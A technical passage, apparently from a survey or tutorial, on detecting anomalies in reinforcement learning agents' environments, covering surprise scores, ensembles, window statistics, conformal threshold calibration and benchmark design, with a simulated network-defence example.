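The autoencoder receives the outcome as part of its input, whereas a dynamics model has to predict it. If a state has several normal outcomes, the autoencoder only needs to be able to rebuild each of them. But it may learn to copy its input, and Mittag and colleagues warn that an expressive autoencoder can reproduce some abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. A designer therefore has to keep the code (the autoencoder's compressed version of its input) short enough to prevent copying but long enough to represent ordinary transitions.

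Prashant and colleagues leave the action out of the model's inputs because they assume a fixed policy in which the state determines the action. This assumption fails if the policy chooses actions at random or has since been retrained. In either case, the designer could add the action to the inputs of the encoder and decoder.

They also found that training on states two steps apart made detection more accurate but delayed the alarm. For states that are only labels, they suggest comparing the outcome with the most frequent next state in training. This would be too strict for the slippery floor, where it would treat one normal move in ten as a deviation.

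### Predicting discrete states

PEDM's Gaussians are appropriate only if the numbers in a state measure something, but tile numbers are just labels. When the robot moves down from tile 2, it reaches tile 6 nine times in ten and otherwise stays on tile 2. A Gaussian fitted to these outcomes has a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Under this Gaussian, tile 5 is almost as likely as tile 6, although the robot can't get there in one move. Tile 2, the only other possible outcome, lies three standard deviations from the mean.

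A network for discrete states should instead output a categorical distribution, meaning one probability for each possible next state. For the robot this takes sixteen outputs that sum to one. The natural anomaly score is the surprise,

−log p(s′ | s, a),

which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Training minimises the average surprise over the log, so the score and the training loss are the same quantity.

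The example network has about 1.2 billion possible observations, far too many for a model to have one output for each. One solution is to predict each of the 52 bits separately and multiply their probabilities. If p_i is the predicted probability that bit i equals 1, the surprise is the sum of −log p_i over the bits that turn out to be 1 and −log(1 − p_i) over the others. This needs only 52 outputs but treats the bits as independent. Suppose a machine's next pattern is equally likely to be 1000 (a scan) or 1011 (an exploit). The last two bits then each have a 0.5 probability of being 1, so the model gives the impossible patterns 1001 and 1010 a probability of 0.25 each, the same as the two real patterns.

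Predicting one of the five valid patterns for each machine is better and takes 13 × 5 = 65 outputs, but it still treats the machines as independent. Suppose an attacker always scans exactly one of four hosts, chosen at random. The model learns that each host has a 25% chance of being scanned. It then gives a scan of one particular host alone a probability of 0.25 × 0.75³, or 0.11, and no scan at all a probability of 0.75⁴, or 0.32, so the impossible outcome is scored as less surprising than a normal one.

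Predicting the machines in sequence avoids this. The model first predicts machine 1, then machine 2 given what happened on machine 1, and so on:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(m₁ | s, a) × p(m₂ | m₁, s, a) × … × p(m₁₃ | m₁, …, m₁₂, s, a).

After a scan on one host, the model can lower the probability of a scan on the others. Encoding the action in the input as a command plus a target machine, instead of one of 145 labels, lets the network apply what it learns about Restore on one server to another. Adding the last few observations to the input would recover some of the hidden state.

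With an ensemble, the designer can average the members' probabilities before taking the logarithm. These probabilities are available directly, so PEDM's sampling is unnecessary. With 1,000 samples, PEDM's minimum rule would in any case give a score of zero to almost any outcome with a probability above 0.3%, because at least one sample would probably match it.

### Rare outcomes and expected surprise

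A high surprise may only mean that the situation is hard to predict. The usual correction is to subtract the surprise the model expects on average in that situation, which is the entropy of its prediction:

H(s, a) = −Σ p(s′ | s, a) log p(s′ | s, a).

Two invented situations show the effect. In one, an attacker picks its next target at random, as Meander does, and twenty different observations are equally likely. In the other, the attacker attempts an exploit that the defender detects 95% of the time.

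| Situation | Outcome | Surprise | Expected surprise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random target | Any of the twenty | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Exploit attempt | Detected | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Exploit attempt | Undetected | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |

With a threshold of 2.5 on the raw surprise, the monitor would raise an alarm every time the attacker picked a random target. Subtracting the entropy removes these alarms. The undetected exploit still scores 2.80, although it normally happens once in twenty attempts. The subtraction cannot fix this, because the outcome is unusual for that situation.

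Averaging the difference between actual and expected surprise over several attempts can reveal a change. If one exploit in twenty goes undetected, the nineteen small negative differences cancel the large positive one and the average is zero. With the stealthy exploit that Potteiger and colleagues added, which goes undetected 90% of the time, the average would be about 2.5. A count table would probably miss this change. With the jammed wheel, each failed move has a surprise of 2.30 against an expected 0.33, so after ten in a row the average difference is almost 2, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

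However, subtracting the entropy can hide unfamiliarity. In an unfamiliar state, the members of an ensemble may contradict each other, which spreads their average prediction over many outcomes and makes the expected surprise high. Suppose each of five models gives nearly all its probability to a different outcome. Each outcome then has an average probability of about 0.2. Its surprise and the entropy of the average prediction are both about 1.61, so the difference is about zero.

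The remedy is to calculate the entropy of each member separately and subtract the mean of these entropies:

score = −log p̄(s′ | s, a) − (1/B) Σ H_b(s, a),

where p̄ is the average prediction and B is the number of members. In the example, each member's entropy is close to zero, so the score stays at 1.61. If all five models had instead agreed that the five outcomes were equally likely, the score would be zero, as it should be for pure chance. The entropy of the average prediction minus the mean entropy of the members is a measure of disagreement, and a monitor can report it as a separate warning before the agent acts.

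### Correcting for the time step

Mittag and colleagues use a similar correction in ACTI-Forward, but they base it on the time step. A model predicts how the state will change, given the current state and action. They treat its errors as Gaussian, which turns each transition into a likelihood q. The score takes three steps to calculate:

i_t = −log q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

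S_t = the average of z over the last 20 steps.

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at the same time step across 20 clean episodes. Some phases of an episode are harder to predict than others, and without this correction the monitor could mistake a difficult phase for an anomaly. Averaging over 20 steps makes detection more accurate but delays it. In one comparison with medium-strength anomalies, the mean delay between the change and the first alarm was 6.2 steps with averaging and 2.2 without.

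ACTI-Forward began as a control experiment for the full method, ACTI. ACTI adds a reverse model that estimates the previous state from the next one, and it scores each transition by the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. Mittag and colleagues reasoned that a transition that is merely hard to predict would be hard in both directions, so the difficulty would cancel out. Adding the reverse model made no measurable improvement. They suggest that the time-step correction may already have removed most of the shared difficulty, and they recommend the simpler ACTI-Forward.

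The paper tested binary data only once, on a small version of the game Breakout with 1,600 binary inputs per observation. It used a fixed random projection to convert these into 128 real numbers, so that changes in state and their covariances had some meaning. The per-machine model would make this projection unnecessary for the example network, and the same averaging works on that model's surprise score.

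The time-step correction is harder to transfer to a live network. In the competition, the attack begins with the episode, so step 10 falls at about the same stage of the attack each time. On a live network, nobody knows how many steps have passed since the attacker arrived. The expected surprise seems a better reference there because it depends on the situation rather than the time step.

Averaging over a long window can also hide a short attack. If an attack involves only three exploits and all three go undetected, their differences add up to about 8.4, but that is only 0.42 per step over a 20-step window. Some changes don't affect the average surprise at all. If twenty targets are equally likely, each has a surprise of 3.00, so the score would stay the same if an attacker started choosing the same target every time.

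### Statistics of a whole window

Nasvytis and colleagues designed their detector DEXTER for faults that show up only over several steps. In tests, they added random noise to the observations or states throughout each episode. Partway through, they made each noise value depend on earlier ones without making the noise stronger. Individual readings remained plausible, and PEDM's one-step errors hardly changed in most of the tests.

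DEXTER takes a window of the last ten values of each state feature and calculates many statistics from it, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 794 statistics per feature. DEXTER passes these statistics to an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random points. An unusual window tends to be alone after a few splits, which gives it a high score. The anomaly score A_t is the average of these scores over all state features.

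An extension, DEXTER+C, accumulates these scores in a running total called a CUSUM:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where Ā is the average score in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm when C_t becomes too large. If the score is only 0.05 above average, the total still reaches 1 after twenty steps. The same total would suit the surprise score, with the expected surprise in place of Ā, and it would not dilute three undetected exploits the way a long average does.

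DEEDEE keeps the windows and the isolation forests but uses only two statistics. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the earlier ones:

k = c × exp(−Σ (x_w − x_i)² / σ²),

where c and σ are constants that the designer sets. Aljaafari and colleagues argue that most anomalies alter either the level of a signal, which the mean captures, or its short-term shape, which k captures. Training took about two seconds in their comparison, while DEXTER needed twenty minutes.

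On bits, however, these two statistics carry very little information. The squared difference between two bits is either 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of earlier bits that differ from the latest, which can be worked out from the mean and the latest bit. For a window of ten bits, only 19 combinations of the two statistics are possible, so a small table of counts could replace the isolation forest. The order of the earlier bits makes no difference, so a scan followed by an exploit can give the same statistics as an exploit followed by a scan.

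For network defence, statistics that are meaningful in that setting would make more sense, such as the number of scans in the last ten steps, the share of scans followed by a detected exploit, or the longest run of attempts on the same target. The longest run would reveal the attacker that stopped choosing at random. Like the count table, these statistics need recalculating whenever the defender's policy changes. Averaging over features, as DEXTER and DEEDEE do, is also risky with 52 bits, because an anomaly in a single bit has a weight of only 1/52.

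### Models with a memory

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses a world model, a network that learns to simulate the agent's environment. Some agents train partly inside such a model. In the paper's main version, the model summarizes earlier observations and actions in a history h. When a new image x arrives, the model produces a distribution over a compact code z for the current situation.

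The score compares this distribution with the one the model predicts from the history alone. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The monitor raises an alarm if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)],

where h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures how far the prediction from the history was off. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no history. In a familiar environment the history predicts well and the left side is small. After a change, such as lava appearing in a grid world, the left side can jump while the right side falls.

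The designer does not have to choose a threshold, which is useful if nobody can say in advance what an anomaly will look like. But without a threshold, there is no simple way to reduce the number of false alarms. The method also needs a well-trained model, since early in training it flags everything as new. Its memory is the main reason to use it on a partially observable network, where two identical observations can require different predictions.

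### Choosing a method

A designer can first set aside some clean episodes and count the steps whose state-action pair or outcome is missing from the count table. Each such step would cause a false alarm. If there are few, as with the scripted attackers in the example, the table is probably the better choice, because anyone can look up why it raised an alarm. If there are many but each machine has only a few patterns, the per-machine surprise score is the natural method to try next. For images, a world model or ACTI-Forward on compressed inputs is more practical. PEDM and ACTI-Forward suit numerical sensor readings, which need no conversion.

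The kind of change matters as much as the size of the state space:

| Expected change | Suitable score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New outcomes in familiar states | Surprise or prediction error | Unfamiliar states where the model still predicts well |
| Unfamiliar states | Ensemble disagreement | Changed outcomes in familiar states |
| Familiar outcomes at a new frequency | Running total of surprise minus expected surprise | Changes among equally likely outcomes |
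| Faults or habits that persist over time | Window statistics | Brief events, and patterns the statistics don't cover |

A reasonable combination for the example network would be the surprise score with a running total, plus ensemble disagreement. The same five models can supply both. Window statistics would be worth adding if the designer expects a patient attacker. But each extra score brings its own false alarms. Two scores that each raise false alarms on 1% of normal steps could together raise them on as many as 2%.

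## Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor described so far gives each step a score, and someone has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Samaddar and colleagues tried four thresholds for their count-based monitor. They ran 1,000 new episodes of 100 steps against each attacker in the training data and counted the episodes with at least one alarm. Nothing had changed since training, so all the alarms were false.

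| Threshold | Meander episodes with an alarm | B_line episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Their written definition could never raise an alarm at zero, so the alarms in the zero row confirm that they ran their algorithm instead.

The jump between the first two rows makes sense if, as seems likely, the probability is a transition's share of the whole log and is not conditional on the state and action. Each log holds a million transitions, so a threshold of 0.00001 flags any transition that occurred fewer than ten times (or exactly ten, under the algorithm), and a 100-step episode can easily include one. If the probabilities were conditional, at most nine state-action pairs in a log could be common enough to produce a value that low, and nine pairs seem too few to trigger an alarm in every Meander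 episode.

The experiment also skipped the most interesting thresholds. Shares of a million-step log are multiples of 0.000001, so nine thresholds lie between "never seen" and "seen at most ten times", and nobody has reported results for any of them.

### The chance of an unseen transition

With a threshold of zero, the alarm means "never seen before". Its false-alarm rate is the probability that a step in an unchanged environment is missing from the log. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), work on it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate, now called Good–Turing, is

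chance of an unseen transition ≈ (number of transitions seen exactly once) / (number of recorded steps).

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain in *Just Wing It* why this works. If one step is removed from the log and its transition doesn't appear in the remaining steps, that step would have been unfamiliar to a monitor built from the rest. Repeating this for every step gives the share of unfamiliar steps, which are exactly those whose transition occurred once in the log.

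A designer can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate from the training log alone. Replaying the log through the finished monitor would not work, because every recorded transition is already in the table, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

Samaddar and colleagues do not report how many transitions occurred once, but their results allow a rough calculation in the other direction. If 1.5% of Meander episodes contain an unseen transition, and the 100 steps of an episode are independent, the chance per step is

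1 − (1 − 0.015)^(1/100) ≈ 0.00015.

Multiplying this rate by a million recorded steps suggests that about 150 transitions occurred exactly once. Fifteen episodes is a small sample, so the true share could plausibly lie between 0.8% and 2.5%. The steps are also not independent, because a visit to an unrecorded state usually causes two alarms in a row. This would put the rate per step closer to 0.0003.

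Dependence can distort the estimate itself much more. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random one in a very large set. Each state it reaches appears many times in a row, so hardly any state appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero even though most of the possible states are missing from the log. The estimate would be too low for the same reason if a network stayed in the same odd condition for several steps.

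Pananjady and colleagues correct this by removing a window of neighbouring steps along with the step they are testing. The window has to be long enough that steps outside it are nearly independent of the tested step. If the log consists of separate episodes, the natural window is the whole episode. The designer counts the steps whose transition appears in no other episode and divides by the total number of steps. The fraction of episodes that contain such a step gives the false-alarm rate per episode, without assuming that steps are independent. For the Meander log, about 150 of the 10,000 training episodes should contain a transition that no other episode shares.

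The same method works for the thresholds that Samaddar and colleagues skipped, because Pananjady and colleagues extend their estimator to items that appear at most a given number of times. In the simple version, the chance of encountering a transition seen at most k times is roughly the share of recorded steps whose transition occurred at most k + 1 times. One pass through the log gives the expected false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

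Applying this to the B_line results gives a puzzling distribution of transition counts. One flagged episode in 1,000 at a threshold of zero implies that only about ten transitions were seen exactly once, or perhaps as many as 50 given sampling error. But 782 flagged episodes at a threshold of 0.00001 imply that about 1.5% of steps use a transition seen ten times or fewer. Those steps, about 15,000 in the log, must involve well over a thousand different transitions. Most logs of this kind have more items seen once than twice, more seen twice than three times, and so on. Here, only about ten transitions would occur once, while more than a thousand would occur between two and eleven times.

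This could happen if B_line's rare transitions were all about equally likely, each occurring roughly ten times in a million steps. It could also happen if the test episodes were more like the training episodes than new ones should be, for instance because the simulator reused its random seeds. In that case, the false-alarm rate at zero would be higher in practice than the 0.1% and 1.5% in the table. Counting the transitions that occur only once in the original logs would help show which explanation is right.

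### Calibrating a score on clean data

Zero is an obvious threshold for a table of counts because it means the agent has never encountered the situation. Surprise scores and prediction errors have no natural cut-off, so the designer has to choose one from the scores themselves. Conformal calibration does this using only the ranks of past scores, so it works whatever the shape of their distribution.

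The designer sets aside some clean steps that played no part in training, scores them and sorts the scores. For n scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, state the rule in this form. With 999 clean scores and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the monitor raises an alarm when a new score is higher than the 990th.

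If the new step is also clean, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when ranked with the old scores. It exceeds the 990th old score only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new score. With fewer than 99 clean scores, k is larger than n and no threshold can meet a 1% target. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest clean score.

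Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an equivalent form that may be more helpful to whoever answers the alarm. With scores that rise for unusual steps, it is

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Raising an alarm when p is at most 0.01 gives the same 1% rate, and p also measures how unusual the step was. If many scores are tied, as they are with a count table, the actual rate can be well below the target. If one setting of the table gives false alarms in almost no episodes and the next gives them in most, no setting can achieve a rate in between.

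The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn that a user with an unlucky set may have a higher rate for as long as they use it. With 999 independent scores and the threshold at the 990th, the actual rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. A cautious designer could use the 995th score instead, which keeps the rate below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets but makes the monitor less sensitive to unfamiliar situations.

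The false-alarm rate is also an average over situations. If a network is quiet 90% of the time and all the false alarms occur in the other 10%, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 10% when the network is active, which is when a human is most likely to be watching. Setting a separate threshold for each situation avoids this, provided each situation has enough clean scores. Similarly, Mittag and colleagues shortened their detector's delay by about 16 steps by adjusting its scores for the normal level at each time step in the episode instead of for one overall level.

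### What dependence does to the 1%

The counting argument assumes that the new score could have come in any position, which is true of shuffled data. But a running agent's steps come in order, and neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so if the last few clean scores were high, the next one probably will be too.

In practice the method often works anyway, and *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) tries to explain why. In its simulations, each prediction error shared random shocks with the t errors before it. The excess over the target error rate was roughly proportional to t/n, and the paper proves a bound that scales the same way. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) had already shown that the guarantee holds with a small penalty when distant steps are nearly independent, but its penalty shrinks more slowly as n grows.

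If scores remain related for 20 steps, 999 consecutive scores allow an error of about two percentage points, ignoring constants, which is twice a 1% target. With 100,000 scores, the error would be about 0.02 points. A designer who wants rare alarms therefore needs far more clean steps than the rank formula requires.

Dependence between scores also makes it harder to tell whether a monitor is working. If a designer calibrates on 999 clean scores and then sees false alarms on 3% of the next 1,000 steps, the standard error of that percentage is about 0.45 points when scores are independent, so 3% would be strong evidence of a bad threshold. If alarms come in runs of ten, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues estimate the correct standard error by dividing the calibration data into blocks and measuring how much the alarm rate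 varies between them. They also show that when dependence fades very slowly, this variation can depart from a bell curve, and using a larger standard error does not fully correct for it.

### From steps to episodes

A low false-alarm rate per step can still produce a high rate per episode. If each step in a familiar situation has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

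| False-alarm rate per step | Clean 100-step episodes with an alarm | Average gap between alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 20 steps |
| 1% | 63% | 100 steps |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 steps |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 steps |

A live network has no episodes, so the time between false alarms is probably the better guide there. If each step lasted a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would mean one false alarm every 100 minutes on average. The zero threshold against Meander, with a rate of 0.00015 per step, would produce one every four or five days.

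False alarms affect fewer episodes when they come in clusters. At the same 1% rate per step, but with alarms in runs of five, only about 18% of episodes would contain a false alarm. The table therefore overstates the share of episodes with false alarms for monitors whose scores change slowly, such as those that average over a window.

To keep false alarms to 1% of episodes, the designer could aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per step, but this requires at least 9,999 clean scores and assumes the scores are independent. Calibrating on whole episodes is safer. The designer takes the highest score from each clean episode and applies the rank rule to those scores. With 999 clean episodes, the threshold is the 990th smallest of these scores, and about 1% of new clean episodes will exceed it. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because only the episodes need to be comparable.

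Setting the threshold this way takes many clean episodes. Mittag and colleagues calibrated DEXTER+C, the detector with a running total, on the highest total in each clean episode. They had 20 calibration episodes for each trained policy, so the lowest per-episode false-alarm rate the rank rule allows is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The detector still raised alarms on 4.2% of clean steps, probably because a running total that has crossed the threshold tends to stay above it for a while. For the example network, where 10,000 episodes took 27 hours to simulate, another 999 would take less than three hours.

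### What calibration can guarantee

Prashant and colleagues make a stronger claim for calibration. They promise guaranteed detection in their title and state that their threshold ensures a true-positive rate (the share of unfamiliar transitions that raise an alarm) of 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. This would be much more valuable than a limit on false alarms, but it doesn't follow from their method.

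The method runs the agent in its training environment for M consecutive steps and collects the reconstruction errors of all five autoencoders. It sorts these 5M errors and uses the one in position δ × 5M as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach this threshold.

If the user wants 95% detection and sets δ to 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors, so 95% of clean errors are also above it. If the five autoencoders' errors were independent, the monitor would raise an alarm on 0.95^5, or 77%, of normal steps. If their errors rose and fell together, the false-alarm rate would be close to 95%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several autoencoders partly to reduce it.

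The calculation uses no unfamiliar transitions, so it cannot by itself show how many of them the monitor will catch. A claim about that number also requires assuming that unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones. This is often reasonable, but a jammed robot that stays on the same tile may be easier to reconstruct than a moving one. The stealthy exploit in the example network is a worse case, because most of its transitions look like ones already in the log.

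Even with that assumption, requiring all five errors to reach the threshold weakens the guarantee. Each error has up to a 5% chance of falling short, and one is enough to prevent the alarm. In the worst case these chances add up to 25%, so the detection rate falls to 75% instead of 95%. The experiments don't test whether the guaranteed rate holds at any particular δ, because they measure AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds.

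The same procedure does provide a useful limit on false alarms. With δ at 0.99, the threshold is the 99th percentile of clean errors, so all five errors will exceed it on at most about 1% of clean steps. This guarantee is weaker than it would be for independent errors, because the errors come from consecutive steps and the five errors from each step are related.

To bound missed detections, a designer needs examples of what the monitor is supposed to catch. Recordings of 99 attacks with a new exploit would support a bound for further attacks of that kind, but not for attacks nobody has thought of, which are the main reason for having a monitor.

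### Two thresholds for one detector

Two recent studies by the same researchers show how much the choice of rule can matter. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) set the threshold for PEDM, the ensemble that compares predicted next states with the actual one, at the highest score on held-out clean data. The later study of ACTI used the 95th percentile for PEDM instead.

| | Highest clean score (July 2026) | 95th percentile (November 2026) |
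|---|---|---|
| Mean detection delay | 271.9 steps | 12.5 steps |
| Environments | 1 | 6 |
| Trained policies | 1 | 10 per environment |
| Types of anomaly | 9 | 4 |

In the July study, PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors and the longest average delay. Its scores usually rose after a change, but rarely above the highest clean score. An episode with no alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, the number of steps left after the change. When a change in dynamics affected only one of the agent's actions, PEDM's average delay was exactly 334 steps, so it missed the change in all 20 episodes.

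The test conditions also differed, and the November study left out several anomalies that are hard to detect. Those omissions cannot explain the whole gap. The July study's nine anomalies included all four from November, and even for the anomaly that PEDM detected fastest in July, the average delay was 115 steps. Differences in severity and environment may account for part of the remaining gap, but the threshold rule probably accounts for most of it.

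The faster alarms came with more false alarms. At the 95th percentile, PEDM raised an alarm on 4.9% of clean steps. In a 500-step episode where the change comes a third of the way through, this means about eight false alarms before the change. False alarms also make the delay look shorter, because Mittag and colleagues measured the time to the first alarm after the change, whatever caused it. A monitor that fired at random on 4.9% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps, so PEDM's 12.5 is a modest improvement.

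A random monitor is an imperfect comparison if false alarms cluster. A detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge had a clean alarm rate of 5.0%, almost the same as PEDM's, and an average delay of 225 steps, probably because its alarms came in long runs with long gaps between them. PEDM scores each step separately, so its false alarms are probably more evenly spread and more likely to shorten the measured delay.

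Using the highest clean score as the threshold is itself a conformal rule, with a target false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out clean steps. With 3,000 steps, this is about one false alarm in 3,000 steps. The target therefore depends on how much data the designer has. Collecting more clean data can only raise the maximum, so the monitor becomes less sensitive as data is added, and a single freak step can set the threshold permanently. A percentile, by contrast, stabilizes as data accumulates.

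A designer can avoid both extremes by choosing the false-alarm rate first. For example, if the target is one false alarm per 1,000 steps and there are 9,999 scores from clean data, the threshold is the 9,990th smallest score. The acceptable rate depends on how many alarms people can investigate and how many of those alarms are real, and the designer can't learn either from the clean data.

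## Testing the detector

A designer can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on clean data, but has to introduce changes deliberately to test whether it detects them. These tests need careful design because a poor one can make a nearly useless detector look excellent.

### The procedure

The designer first freezes the policy so that the agent stops learning. Otherwise the agent's behaviour could change during the test, and the monitor might react to that change instead of to an unfamiliar situation. The frozen agent then runs in its normal environment to produce clean episodes. The designer splits these into separate sets, because reusing training episodes in the test would make the monitor look better than it is. In their study of ACTI, the detector with a forward and a reverse model, Mittag and colleagues used 30 episodes to train each detector, 20 to learn how its score normally varies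 over an episode, 20 to set the alarm threshold and 20 for the test.

The designer then adds faults, such as a noisy sensor or a jammed control. A fault usually starts partway through an episode and lasts until the end, so the designer knows which steps are normal. The monitor scores every step without this information.

Each fault should be tested at several strengths. A researcher who chooses them after seeing the scores could favour one detector. Mittag and colleagues chose theirs before running any detector. They measured how much each setting changed the data and picked five levels, from about 20% to 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce. Nasvytis and colleagues graded their noise by how much it reduced the reward of an agent trained with it, using reductions of about 1%, 25% and 50%. Reward seems the better scale for a monitor that calls a human, because a change that barely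 affects the agent may not be worth anyone's time. In network defence, though, a change that has not yet reduced reward may be the start of an attack.

The test should also cover several independently trained policies. Episodes from one policy share the same learned behavior and the same trained monitor, so even a thousand of them can give a misleading result. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment, replaced none for poor performance, and treated each policy as a single observation in their statistics.

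### What to measure

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection comes closer than AUROC to measuring how the detector will perform in use. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of faulty steps exceed it, then counts the share of clean steps that also exceed it. A useless detector flags about 95% of clean steps. A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms by this measure. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the test suite that Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, the best detector for a jammed control had an AUROC of 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty steps meant flagging 51% of the clean ones. The 95% standard is strict, since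 one alarm soon after a change is enough to call a human. Its threshold also can't be set in advance, because it depends on scores from the fault itself. The designer should therefore also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold the monitor will use.

The average detection delay is hard to interpret because a missed fault counts as a delay of all the steps left in the episode. With 334 steps left, an average delay of 50 could mean that the detector caught every fault after 50 steps, or that it caught 85% of faults immediately and missed the other 15%. Reporting the share of missed faults separately would distinguish these cases.

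### Recorded faults and live faults

A tester can add a fault to a recording of a clean episode or apply it while the agent is running. Editing a recording takes less effort and allows an exact comparison, since the edited and original versions differ only in the fault. This method suits faults in the monitor's own data feed, such as noise or missing readings.

Editing a recording isn't a suitable way to simulate faults in the agent's actions or the environment's dynamics. Suppose a recording has the robot moving right along tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4. To imitate a wheel that jams on tile 2, a tester might change the third entry from 3 to 2. The robot now appears to stay on tile 2 and then jump straight to tile 4. A monitor would probably flag the jump, which no jammed robot would make. A robot with a real jam would stay on tile 2 and keep trying to move right, and a one-step monitor could miss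 that.

OOD-RL-Bench has four live faults and five recorded ones. In the live version of the jammed control, the log keeps the action the policy chose, but the simulator may carry out a different one, as would happen if nobody knew about the jam.

Sensor faults can need live testing too. If the policy and the monitor read the same faulty sensor, the policy will choose different actions, and an edited recording can't show the consequences. Mittag and colleagues added all their sensor faults to recordings. In the older benchmark from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), Danesh and Fern corrupted the readings before they reached the policy. Their approach is more realistic for the example network, where the defender and the monitor receive the same 52 bits.

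### The drift problem

A detector's scores often change during a normal episode. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, a model may predict the descent well but contact with the ground badly. In the example network, the attacker starts with one host and may control several by step 80, so late observations are probably harder to predict than early ones. If a tester compares steps after a fault with earlier steps from the same episode, this normal change counts as detecting the fault.

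A detector that outputs only the number of the current time step can get a high AUROC, even though it has no information about faults. If a fault starts at step 167 and lasts until the end of the episode, every faulty step has a higher number than every step before the fault, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. If the fault instead starts at a random time, with all starting times equally likely, and the tester pools the steps of many episodes, the AUROC is still 0.83.

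To keep elapsed time from affecting the result, the tester compares each faulty episode with a fault-free run that has the same random seed, using scores from the same time steps after the fault began. A detector that only counts time steps then gives identical scores in both runs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

The choice of comparison made a large difference in OOD-RL-Bench. When Mittag and colleagues used the old comparison, of late steps with early ones, the detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge had an average AUROC of 0.901, almost as high as PEDM's 0.935. When they used clean twins, its average fell to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only to 0.874.

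Mittag and colleagues also measured the drift directly, by pretending that a fault had started in clean episodes. The detector that fell to 0.539 distinguished the "faulty" steps with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Two detectors scored below 0.5, at 0.457 and 0.376. Their scores tended to fall during a normal episode, so the old comparison would have underestimated them. In the later ACTI study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, separated late from early steps in clean data.

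Subtracting the drift from the original AUROC instead would penalise good detectors, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If a detector scores 0.675 on clean episodes, the correction removes 0.175, so even perfect detection would score 0.825. Mittag and colleagues report such a correction as a diagnostic.

Clean twins don't remove every effect of drift, because the AUROC calculation compares each faulty score with all the twin's scores after the fault began, not just the one from the same step. Suppose the twin's score rises steadily from 0 to 10 over that period, and the fault adds 0.5 at every step. The faulty run then scores higher than its twin at every step, but the AUROC is only about 0.55. A detector that corrects for the time step avoids this problem, which may be one reason the correction helped ACTI.

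With a live fault, the two runs also separate over time, because the agent responds to the fault and ends up in different states. The comparison therefore includes the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself. For the jammed control, the best detector in OOD-RL-Bench only estimates how common the current state is. It had no information about the control, but it detected the fault because the spacecraft had drifted into unusual positions.

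### Results from OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, using one trained policy and 20 faulty episodes per fault. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, followed by a detector based on statistics of recent readings, at 0.839. Simple ensemble disagreement scored 0.720. A running total of deviations from normal readings should in theory work well for detecting lasting changes, but it scored 0.495, no better than chance.

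The averages hide large differences between faults. The table gives the result of the best detector for each one.

| Fault | How applied | Best AUROC | Clean steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to readings | Recording | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings replaced by zero at random | Recording | 0.998 | 0% |
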